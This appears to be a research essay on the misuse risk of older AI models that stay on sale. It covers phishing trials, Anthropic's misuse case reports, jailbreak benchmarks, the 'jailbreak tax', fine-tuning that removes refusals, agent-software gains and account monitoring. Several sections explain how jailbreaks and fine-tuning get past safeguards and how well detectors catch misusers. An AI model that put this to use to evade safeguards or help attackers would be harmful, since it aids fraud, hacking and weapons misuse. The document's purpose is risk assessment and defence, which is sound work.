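Opus 4.6 has Anthropic's stronger ASL-3 protections, so a model can be well guarded against biological weapons but almost unguarded against another harm. Scott writes that a researcher who reported the problem through Anthropic's bug bounty received only automated replies.

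The test is better evidence of how well Anthropic enforces its rules on older models than of how dangerous those models are. Most explicit fiction harms nobody, and people who want it can get it from other models. Withdrawing Opus 4.6 for this reason would prevent very little harm.

### How good does a phishing email have to be?

*Phishing* means sending deceptive messages to get people to click a link, reveal a password or send money. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest controlled study of personalized AI phishing so far. The researchers sent harmless test emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. For the personalized AI emails, they used only open-weight models that they ran on their own computers.

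| Type of email | Emails delivered | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized, written by AI | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Personalized, written by a researcher | 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |

The first rate is a share of the emails sent. As a share of those delivered, like the other three, it would be 10.4%.

Personalized AI phishing emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, but part of that difference may come from who received them. Everyone in the personalized groups had some public information online, while most people in the generic groups had none. Among people with public information online, 3.3% to 7.6% clicked on generic emails, depending on the subgroup. The click rates may also differ from those in a real attack. The university had warned staff about the phishing exercise, which probably lowered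 the rates, but it had also set its spam filter to let the emails through.

Phishing emails can clearly work better than these models' emails did. The researcher's emails had more than twice the click rate, and even with only 99 of them, the 95% range for that rate is about 17% to 34%. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from one of the institutes behind the study, predicts that more powerful models would get more clicks.

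For a criminal who wants many victims, though, the AI model is the better choice despite its weaker writing. Each AI email cost about $0.03, while the researcher spent seven minutes on each human email. If that time costs $30 an hour, a click costs about $14 with the human emails and $0.30 with the AI ones. The better writing is worth the extra money mainly when the target is one particular executive rather than any of several thousand employees.

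Earlier trials suggest that AI phishing improved quickly after 2023. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30–44% of people clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69–79% for emails that people wrote using an expert set of rules. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 54% of people clicked on fully automated AI emails, the same rate as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails. An earlier version of that paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), predicted that models would soon surpass the experts.

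The improvement may not have come from better models alone. According to Czybik and colleagues, the 2023 study did not tailor its emails to individuals, whereas the later one used a tool that profiled each person. The later trial was also small, with 101 people in four groups, so one extra click changes a group's rate by about four percentage points.

More information about the target can make the same model's emails more convincing. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, write emails for 180 American workers using four levels of detail about their jobs. With each extra level, the odds that a participant would say they'd click rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants knew the emails were fake and only stated what they would do, so the study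 is better evidence about what makes an email convincing than about real click rates.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent phishing emails written by several companies' models to 108 older volunteers, and 12 (11%) clicked on at least one. Meta's models got 8 clicks from 91 emails, Grok 3 from 83, Claude 1 from 22, and neither DeepSeek (40 emails) nor GPT (33) got any. These results give no sign that stronger models write more effective scams, but they can't rule it out. GPT's zero clicks from 33 emails are compatible with a true rate of about 10%, which is higher than the rate for Meta's models. In a separate test of whether models would write such emails, Claude and GPT-5 complied least often.

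None of these trials gave an old and a new model the same targets and the same information. The evidence suggests that models from 2024 could already match human experts at phishing under favorable conditions. It also suggests that any advantage a newer model has probably matters less to a mass phisher than low cost and good information about the targets.

### What people used Claude for in 2026

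The operations in Anthropic's September report include hacking, fraud, propaganda and surveillance, and all but one ran on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. They are the company's most notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026, so they don't represent typical misuse.

One espionage operation targeted more than 20 organizations, including government ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Public reporting links the group behind it to the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. The group used AI at every stage and took hundreds of gigabytes of data. It copied more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government agency.

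Another set of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also broke into a software company and extracted the data of about 200 of its customers. In another break-in, they took full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

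Anthropic says that none of the attacks depended on a technique that defenders had never seen. The main change was that AI did work that had previously required a skilled team. So a model can do serious damage without discovering anything new.

However, hacking is only partly a saturating harm. Anthropic wrote that even a year earlier, campaigns on this scale would have needed many skilled operators, which suggests that recent improvements in models made a difference. One Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, without success, presumably because it expected that model to be more useful than the ones already available. Older models remain good enough for attacking the many organizations that protect themselves badly, but a stronger model may also let attackers break into better-protected ones.

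A more capable model would add less in the fraud case. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which most of the profiles were AI personas, though it advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages. At one message a minute for eight hours a day, writing that many would have taken about 350 people working every day. The messages were small talk, which doesn't require a frontier model. The studio also hired some real people for tasks such as live video calls, and a small model from another company suggested replies for them.

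Stronger refusal training might not have done much to stop this fraud, because the individual conversations looked like ordinary role-play. Anthropic could see the fraud only by looking at the whole operation. A developer may therefore prevent more of this kind of misuse on an old model by monitoring accounts than by improving refusals.

Reaching an audience was usually the limiting factor in propaganda. A French advertising company used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of the articles drew little visible response. Across the nine influence operations that Anthropic describes, the widest genuine reach came when state media distributed the content through their existing channels. A more capable model might write better articles, but it could not provide a distribution channel such as a radio station.

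### Why almost none of it ran on Fable

Fable and Mythos are nearly absent from these cases, as we would expect if strong safeguards on the newest models push malicious users towards older ones. Anthropic's clearest example is Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities by collecting its answers. Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful, and Zhipu gave up. Anthropic observed Zhipu's employees switching to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker."

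This is unusually direct evidence that people compare safeguards when choosing a model. But the main replacement for Fable was the other company's best model, and Zhipu used Opus 4.6 mostly to grade that model's answers. So the main gap in safeguards for this purpose was probably another company's newest model rather than Anthropic's old one. The bird flu researcher who could get help only from Anthropic's weaker models is a second example of deflection.

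Neither example shows why the hackers and fraudsters used the models they did. Much of the pattern could be due to when the models became available. Fable 5 was not publicly available until June 9, so people could have used it on at most 84 of the 274 days from December to August. The fraudsters in the dating-app case that Anthropic measured in April could not have used it.

Delays in detection shorten that period further. The report counts operations that Anthropic had already found and stopped, and an investigation can take weeks or months. If a group began misusing Fable in July, Anthropic might not have discovered it by the end of August. But Fable's classifiers check every request, which should make misuse easier to spot than on a less closely monitored model.

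Price may also have played a part. Dubach (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, lists Fable 5.1 at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output, twice the launch prices of Opus 4.6 (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The difference could explain why someone would choose an Opus model over Fable, but not why anyone would now choose Opus 4.6 over the newer Opus 5.5, which costs $4 for input and $20 for output. Price also does little to explain the choices of attackers who don't pay. One activist hacker in Anthropic's report worked for a month using only stolen access keys, and an attacker in the ShinyHunters cases used a victim's key for about three weeks.

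For the hacking cases as a group, Anthropic names only the model families (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), so we can't tell how many attackers were using a legacy model. These families include recent models. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's flagship when it came out in February 2026, and Opus 4.8 was still the substitute for Fable in June. The cases show that people can do serious damage without the most capable class of model, but they are weaker evidence that people seek out models because they are old.

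Anthropic could test the deflection theory by publishing how many misuse attempts it blocked on Fable, or by comparing the rate of misuse per million conversations on each model before and after June. If malicious users moved because of Fable's safeguards, the rate on the Opus models should have risen once some of those users had tried Fable and failed.

### What the riskiest hackers had in common

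In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, before the release of Fable 5. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact.

Most users wanted help with preparation, and about two-thirds used Claude to develop malware. The highest-risk users were more likely to use it for hands-on work inside a network they had already broken into. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude to move between computers on a victim's network, but their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

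Technical skill predicted risk poorly. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. The number of different techniques a user tried predicted risk about as poorly, and whether someone used the chat interface, the API or a coding tool made no measurable difference. Phishing aimed at particular people was about as common among the lowest-risk users as among the highest-risk ones.

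Part of this result follows from how Guru and colleagues built the score. They award points for the model's contribution and for impact, so someone who uses Claude inside a victim's network is likely to score highly. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

Even so, the study shows which abilities matter when we judge an old model. Many models can write a phishing email or a piece of malware. A legacy model that can work through a victim's network with little supervision is more dangerous, and some models from 2025 could already do this. The only account that scored 100 belonged to an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Its operators had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of the attack by itself.

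The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. Anthropic also released stronger models that year, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and their greater abilities may explain part of it. If so, a model from early 2025 is probably less useful for live attacks than one from early 2026, although both are now old.

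### Smaller harms and how to count them

Someone who accepts this evidence could still defend light safeguards on older models, because these harms are smaller per case than a biological attack, easier to detect and often possible without AI.

The first point is correct, but small harms add up. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures that more than 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over lost nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, or about $33,000 each. If older AI models increased those losses by 1%, victims would lose about another $49 million a year. Raising the yearly probability of a $16 trillion disaster like COVID-19 by about 1 in 330,000 would add the same expected cost.

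Whether pandemics or this fraud should be the greater worry depends heavily on how much an old model raises the chance of a pandemic. Anyone who thinks it might add even 1 in 100,000 per year should worry more about pandemics. The fraud should be the greater worry for someone confident that the model can't help with a pandemic at all, and showing that the model lacks ability in biology does nothing to address that risk.

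Frequent harms are also easier to notice and correct. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's trial had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the Russian group, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the dating apps, but only after the attackers had taken the data and thousands of people had spent time talking to fake partners. Detection still lets the developer and the victims learn from each case, which a catastrophe may not allow.

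Criminals can do much of this without AI. Francia and colleagues cite an industry group that recorded just over a million phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025. In the German study, the human researcher easily beat the models. For someone who can already write a good scam, AI mostly makes the work faster and cheaper. That can still mean many more victims, as the dating apps show.

The harms therefore call for different judgments about the same old model:

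| Harm | Would a newer model help much more? | Could a free model replace the old one? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit text | No | Yes |
| Mass phishing | Perhaps somewhat | Largely |
| Propaganda | Probably not, since the audience is the limit | Largely |
| Fake dating profiles | Probably not | Probably |
| Breaking into networks | Yes, for well-protected victims | Only partly, at least in early 2026 |

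For the harms in the first four rows, better safeguards on one company's old model would mostly make people switch to something else. The developer may still want to keep its own product from being used for fraud, but the public would gain little unless other developers did the same.

The last row is different because free models do not seem to have been a full substitute for Claude in this work yet. The attackers in Anthropic's report stole access keys and bought access through unauthorized resellers when they could have downloaded another model for free, although some of them may simply have taken whatever key they found. An older model that is good enough to break into many organizations, and still better than any free model, can have a substantial net misuse risk even if it is of no use to someone planning a biological attack.

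## How the gaps in safeguards and capability are measured, and how they shift after release

Whether an old model adds risk depends on how much more easily people can get harmful help from it than from its successor, and how much less that help is worth. Researchers usually measure these with separate tests, and neither kind covers the requests that matter most, which are both difficult and dangerous. The questions in tests of dangerous knowledge are often innocuous enough that any model will answer them. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one leading set. The requests in refusal tests are dangerous, but fairly weak models can carry out most of them.

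### Fifty hard questions that Claude refuses

Brown and colleagues assembled 50 biology questions that are too hard for small open-weight models and that a well-guarded model should refuse. They first asked each model the questions directly, then tried several jailbreaks, with up to twelve requests per question. The score is the share of questions for which the model gave the correct harmful answer. The first results came out in June 2025, and a later revision added GPT-5.

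| Model | Asked directly | With the most effective of four jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% |

A model gets no credit for refusing a question, so its score is the share of questions it answers multiplied by its accuracy on those. A score of 15% could come from a model that answered 15% of the questions, all correctly, or from one that answered 60% by guessing among four options. The score is close to what an attacker cares about, but a developer can't tell from it whether a low result is due to good safeguards or to a lack of knowledge.

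The older of the two Claude models did better, mostly because it was less willing to answer. According to Brown and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only about 3% of the questions when asked directly, so it could not have scored higher however much it knew. Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have answered at least 15%. This may be because developers also try to reduce wrongful refusals in each new model, and a model that refuses less may answer more borderline harmful requests.

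Newer OpenAI models didn't always have stronger safeguards either. OpenAI released o3-mini several months after GPT-4o, but o3-mini gave nearly twice as many harmful answers. GPT-5 then gave almost none. Someone who switched from GPT-5 back to o3-mini in 2025 would have found far weaker safeguards, but going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet back to 3.5 Sonnet would have meant using a model that refused more.

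Brown and colleagues' choice of questions makes Claude look better than it should. They started with 4,800 candidates and kept the 4,042 on which three strong models agreed about the answer. They then kept only the 1,227 that Claude refused, and finally removed the ones that weaker models could answer. Claude had failed to refuse about 70% of the 4,042 questions, but none of those failures counted against it when it was compared with other models.

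GPT-5 had no such advantage, so its 1.3% is more impressive than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 3.0%. The filter could also have widened the gap between the two Claude models, if Claude 3.5 Sonnet did more of the filtering than 3.7. A smaller bias may work against OpenAI's models, because GPT-4.1 was one of the three models whose agreement determined the correct answers, and its relatives may share some of its mistakes.

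Each of the 50 questions is worth two percentage points, so GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by less than one question, and the two Claude models differ by six. The figure for o3 needs extra caution because Brown and colleagues also write that o3 refuses more than 90% of the questions, and it could not then answer 31.3% correctly under the same conditions.

The last column matters more for a legacy model than the first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 looked about equally safe when asked directly, but the best jailbreak raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 46.7% and GPT-5's to only 18.7%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing if each question had four options. A developer that tested its old model only with direct requests would have missed most of this difference.

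Brown and colleagues also found that a weak unguarded model and a strong guarded one can together give more help than either alone. Testing one model at a time can therefore understate how much help an attacker could get. The earlier formula can too, because it treats each person as using a single endpoint.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. This reflects the effort needed to evade safeguards more closely than a count of harmful answers does. The institute tested safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes to jailbreak because a publicly known weakness worked on it. The second required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

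This is good evidence that safeguards can improve greatly in six months. It is weaker evidence about what happens when one company replaces a model, because the institute does not name the two systems, which may come from different companies. The institute also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

Seven hours is short compared with the projects in the uplift model. In the earlier example of a ten-week attempt, people preferred the old model only if evading the new one's safeguards took more than 3.2 weeks, or 128 hours at 40 hours a week. An expert who needs seven hours would therefore choose the new model. A beginner would choose the old one only if they needed about 18 times as long as the expert, which is plausible because the institute expects beginners to take far longer. But if someone publishes a jailbreak, a beginner can evade the safeguards in almost no time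 until the developer fixes it, and for some old models nobody may be working on a fix.

Jailbreak times also vary with the type of harm. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, gives about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have put most of their effort into safeguards against biological misuse. If a recent model takes only 10 minutes to jailbreak for fraud, an old model can save a fraudster 10 minutes at most, so its weak refusals add little to the risk of fraud. They matter more for harms where the newest models are well protected.

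More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute compared many models and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. It attributes the rest mainly to how much effort companies put into their defenses and which systems they apply them to. It also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent systems. An older model with up-to-date classifiers could therefore be better protected than another company's new release.

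The measured times are going out of date. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Computing can replace some of the expert's hours, so a well-equipped attacker today may need less time than experts recorded in 2025. Defenses have also improved, as the fruitless bug bounty for Fable 5 suggests.

### How much ability survives a jailbreak

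Getting an answer is only part of what an attacker needs, because a jailbreak can also make the answer worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define this loss as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

*jailbreak tax* = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without it

If a model normally gets 80% of questions right but only 60% when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax is 25%, because its accuracy has fallen by a quarter. The calculation leaves out questions that the model still refuses, so the tax measures the quality of the answers separately from how often the jailbreak succeeds.

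Instructions for a weapon are hard to grade, so Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers, then jailbroke the models and checked their answers. Of eight kinds of attack, some barely reduced accuracy, while the worst reduced it by 92% in mathematics. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost. Jailbreaks also reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy by up to 26% on arithmetic problems with a violent theme, which its ordinary safety training led it to refuse.

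A high jailbreak success rate can therefore make a model seem more dangerous than it is. A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards nearly every time but ruins most of the answers is of little use for a long project, especially to a beginner who can't tell which answers are wrong.

Anthropic cited this kind of loss as reassuring in its May 2025 safeguards report and again in February 2026. Three months later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team of the company's own researchers, advised against relying on it. The paper tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless biology and science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting lost only 7.7%.

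The weaker model starts with less ability and loses a larger share of it when jailbroken, which seems at first to support light safeguards on weaker models. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

The effect on net risk could be large. In the earlier example, the old model gave people a 0.17-point better chance of success for each week of work, compared with 0.10 without AI. If a jailbreak reduced the old model's figure by a third, it would fall to about 0.11, and 80% of the uplift would disappear. If the jailbreak reduced it by only 5%, about 12% of the uplift would disappear. (This assumes that usefulness falls in proportion to accuracy on test questions, which may not be true.)

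The smaller loss is probably more realistic for many old models, because refusal training is often their only real barrier. Many of the 28 jailbreaks came from bounty hunters and expert testers attacking better-protected systems. Zhu and colleagues found that the more text a jailbreak added to a request, the more it tended to reduce the model's ability. An attacker who has to get past classifiers as well as refusals may need an elaborate jailbreak and have to accept worse answers, while a simpler jailbreak is often enough against refusals alone. Several of the simpler jailbreaks lowered the ability of Sonnet 4 and the stronger models by less than 10%, and one caused almost no loss even on Haiku 4.5.

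Attackers can also try several jailbreaks and keep the one that gives the best answers, so a persistent person could get more from Haiku 4.5 than the average loss of 33.1% implies.

The strongest attack on the best-guarded models also caused a loss close to zero. The automated technique that AISI announced got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers on three models, and reduced those models' ability by less than 5%. The next best jailbreak got up to 84% of the requests through and reduced ability by 10–14%. So the jailbreak tax probably offers the most protection against moderately skilled people who attack a well-guarded model, and less when the model is easy to jailbreak or the attacker is highly skilled.

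This also helps explain why the UK AI Security Institute reports that its universal jailbreaks produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The institute and Anthropic can both be right, because Anthropic was describing most of the jailbreaks it had seen, not just ones that experts had developed until they worked well, as the institute's had. The institute's finding is the better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

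Researchers disagree about whether the jailbreak tax falls as models improve. Nikolić and colleagues found no such trend across three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, while Zhu and colleagues found a clear one across the Claude models. The two teams used different jailbreaks, and the later study, by Zhu and colleagues, also asked the questions in ten different ways and kept the best score for each jailbreak. That is closer to how a skilled attacker would behave, and it would tend to make the measured loss smaller. The later study also covers much more capable models, so it is more relevant to a 2025 model that is still on sale in late 2026. Neither study settles the question for a model such as Claude Opus 3, which is older than any that Zhu and colleagues tested.

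The loss of accuracy from jailbreaking also depends on the task. On average across the Claude models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recall and by 21.8% on one that requires a lot of reasoning. The average loss was 40% in a preliminary experiment where Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. If that result holds, jailbroken models may lose more of their usefulness for breaking into a network than for answering biology questions. However, the experiment used a small set of jailbreaks, and a hacker who can disguise the purpose of the work may not need a jailbreak.

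### Better software for the same model

A model's abilities can grow after its developer measures them, contrary to an assumption of the inability argument. The weights stay the same, but people can get more out of them as the software around the model improves. Agent software lets a model use tools, keep track of a long task and check its own work. Developers keep improving this software after a model's release, and much of it also works with old models.

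The UK AI Security Institute measured how much agent software improves a model's performance on SWE-bench, a set of real software engineering tasks. In late 2024, the best agent software raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with only basic software. The best agent built on the previous generation of models generally outperformed the newest model with basic software. The advantage of better software had shrunk in the institute's most recent tests, possibly because the benchmark had become too easy to show a difference.

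The institute found a similar effect in hacking. Two weeks of work on the agent software raised one model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved software, the model also reached a 25% success rate using about 13% as much text processing as before. An attacker targeting many victims could therefore make more than seven times as many attempts on the same budget.

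A gain of that size could change how a developer classifies a model. Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.04 below the threshold on one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, so less than half of the 10-point gain would put it above the threshold, though nobody has shown that better software helps as much in virology as in hacking. Sonnet 4 has a larger margin in the planning trial, but that trial dates from around the model's release in May 2025, and someone planning an attack now could combine Sonnet 4 with much better tools.

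Better software usually helps the successor too, so it does not necessarily make the old model more attractive by comparison. If both improve by the same proportion, their relative usefulness stays the same, but the old model still becomes more helpful compared with no AI. A claim that the old model is too limited to enable misuse depends on this second comparison.

Some developers try to allow for capability gains after release when they test their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, a review that scores companies' safety policies, quotes one developer's promise to test its models with the "tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use. The review gave that developer only 25% on this item and asked for more detail about how it accounts for later improvements. It also noted that users can often improve a reasoning model's results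 by paying for more computing while it works. Testing with current tools is a sensible way to decide on a release, but the result gradually goes out of date if the model stays available for a year or two.

### When customers can retrain the model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune. Before fine-tuning, all three refused almost every harmful request, and the highest score on a test of harmful answers was 6%. Afterward, every model scored above 80% and refused very little.

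The fine-tuned models' answers were generally detailed, but the test scored how specific and convincing they were, not whether they were correct. Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning does little damage to a model's abilities. In the study by Nikolić and colleagues, it was one of the attacks that largely preserved accuracy. If customers can retrain a model without effective checks, it is therefore safest to assume that an attacker can get close to its full ability.

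Murphy and colleagues wrote that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped the attacks they used, though not necessarily more sophisticated ones. Their results describe the services as they were in early 2025. By February 2026, Anthropic had its data filter and automatic refusal checks in place, though it could turn them off in a very few low-risk cases, negotiated individually. A fine-tuned version of a model also gets the same level of protection as the original, so a customer's version of a heavily protected model should still have classifiers that check its answers, the kind of filter Murphy and colleagues recommended.

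Anthropic's lightly protected models don't have those blocking classifiers. If the data filter and the automatic checks both miss a harmful customer, little else prevents that customer from using the model's full ability. The inability argument covers this case, because Anthropic tested Sonnet 4 with its safeguards removed. The argument would be weaker if fine-tuning also gave the model new abilities. A customer who trained an old model on good data about a narrow subject might make it better at that subject than it was when its developer tested it.

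In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute still listed access to fine-tuning as a possible source of hard-to-fix weaknesses. A developer could reduce this risk for an old model by refusing new fine-tuning jobs while still serving the model to existing customers. That would inconvenience far fewer people than retiring the model.

### Aging safeguards and better free models

Mcmurchie's argument that a model with fixed refusals gets easier to jailbreak over time is plausible, but most studies can't show how quickly this happens because they compare different models at about the same time. A proper measurement would repeat the same safeguard test on the same model a year apart, using up-to-date attack tools each time. Repeating the test with the old tools would show only that the model hadn't changed.

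As an old model becomes easier to misuse, free open-weight models are catching up with it. According to outside data cited by the UK AI Security Institute, open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones in late 2025. If that lag holds, a model that was at the frontier a year ago probably has an open-weight equivalent in general ability, with no classifiers or account monitoring. The old model's uplift compared with no AI may then be higher than ever even as its net misuse risk falls, because attackers who lost access to it could switch to an open-weight model that is about as good.

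The lag is an average across general tests, and some skills may take longer to spread. Hackers' preference for Claude in 2026 suggests that free models had not fully caught up at hacking. The comparison also assumes that the old model was once at the frontier. A small model that was already behind at release may have had a free equivalent from the start.

The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models are useful even though they can't keep an ability out of reach forever. They give governments and companies time to prepare, for example by fixing software or improving public health. A weakly guarded older model matters most if it makes an ability available during that period. Once free models offer the same ability, strengthening the older model's safeguards adds hardly any time.

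### Watching accounts

A company that hosts an older model can still see how people use it, ban accounts and add safeguards if the risk increases.

The operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report show that monitoring can catch serious misuse. The share it catches is unknown because nobody has a count of the cases it missed.

Brown and colleagues tested how well automatic detectors can identify harmful users. They scored each detector by how often it would rank a harmful user above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Including a user's most suspicious past requests raised the best detector's score from 0.71 to 0.86, but a smaller detector's score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. So a user's history helps if the detector is capable enough to use it. False alarms rose sharply when harmful requests were only a small part of a user's history.

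False alarms are a serious problem because malicious users are rare. Suppose 100 of an old model's million users are malicious, and a detector better than the ones in this study flags 80% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 80 malicious users and 9,999 innocent ones. The developer couldn't reasonably ban everyone it flagged, so staff would have to review about 126 accounts for each malicious user they found.

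In May 2025, Anthropic planned to use slower, more thorough checks of past conversations to find jailbreaks that its real-time classifiers had missed. By February 2026, it had given this work a lower priority because the results had not been actionable enough. That decision concerned biological and chemical weapons, where real cases are very rare. Checking past conversations is probably more useful against fraud and hacking, since there are more cases to learn from and the activity often continues for weeks.

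### What a re-test would have to show

A developer that keeps an old model on sale can also repeat its tests. Running the original tests again in the original way would be of little use, since the model would get about the same scores. A useful re-test would have to establish several things about the model as people can use it now:

1. **Its full ability is still below the limit.** Testers should remove the safeguards and use the best agent software and tools available at the time of the test. If customers can fine-tune the model, testers should do that too. The top of the estimated range should be below the limit, as in the original trials.
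2. **Evading its safeguards still takes long enough.** Testers should begin with jailbreaks that are already public, because most attackers will, and record both the time taken and the quality of the answers. The result that matters is the jailbreak that preserves the most ability, and how long it keeps working before the developer fixes it or bans the account.
3. **The safeguards work on every endpoint.** A check can find a gap only on the endpoints it includes, so it should cover internal routes such as Anthropic's contractor platforms as well as the public ones.
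4. **The alternatives have not changed the answer.** Testers should give the same tasks to the newer model and to the best free ones.

The time needed to evade the safeguards is essential evidence only if the model's full ability is close to the limit or above it.

The comparison will also favor a developer's current model if the developer selects questions that this model refuses, as Brown and colleagues did with Claude. It would be fairer to have outside experts choose the questions before anyone sees how the models respond, and to keep some questions secret so that nobody can train a model to refuse just those.

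A developer could regularly run cheap automated tests on its old models and hold a new human trial only if a model's scores rise by more than an agreed amount. That amount would have to be very small for Haiku 4.5 but could be larger for a much weaker model such as Opus 3.

Testing old models once a year is probably too infrequent. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk exceeded the developer's limit three months after someone released a universal jailbreak, and the institute's team made its agent software much better in only two weeks. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, and these reports would be a natural place for new results on old models. Its February report gave fresh results for Opus 4.6 on many tests, but for the lightly protected models it relied on a planning trial that was then about nine months old.
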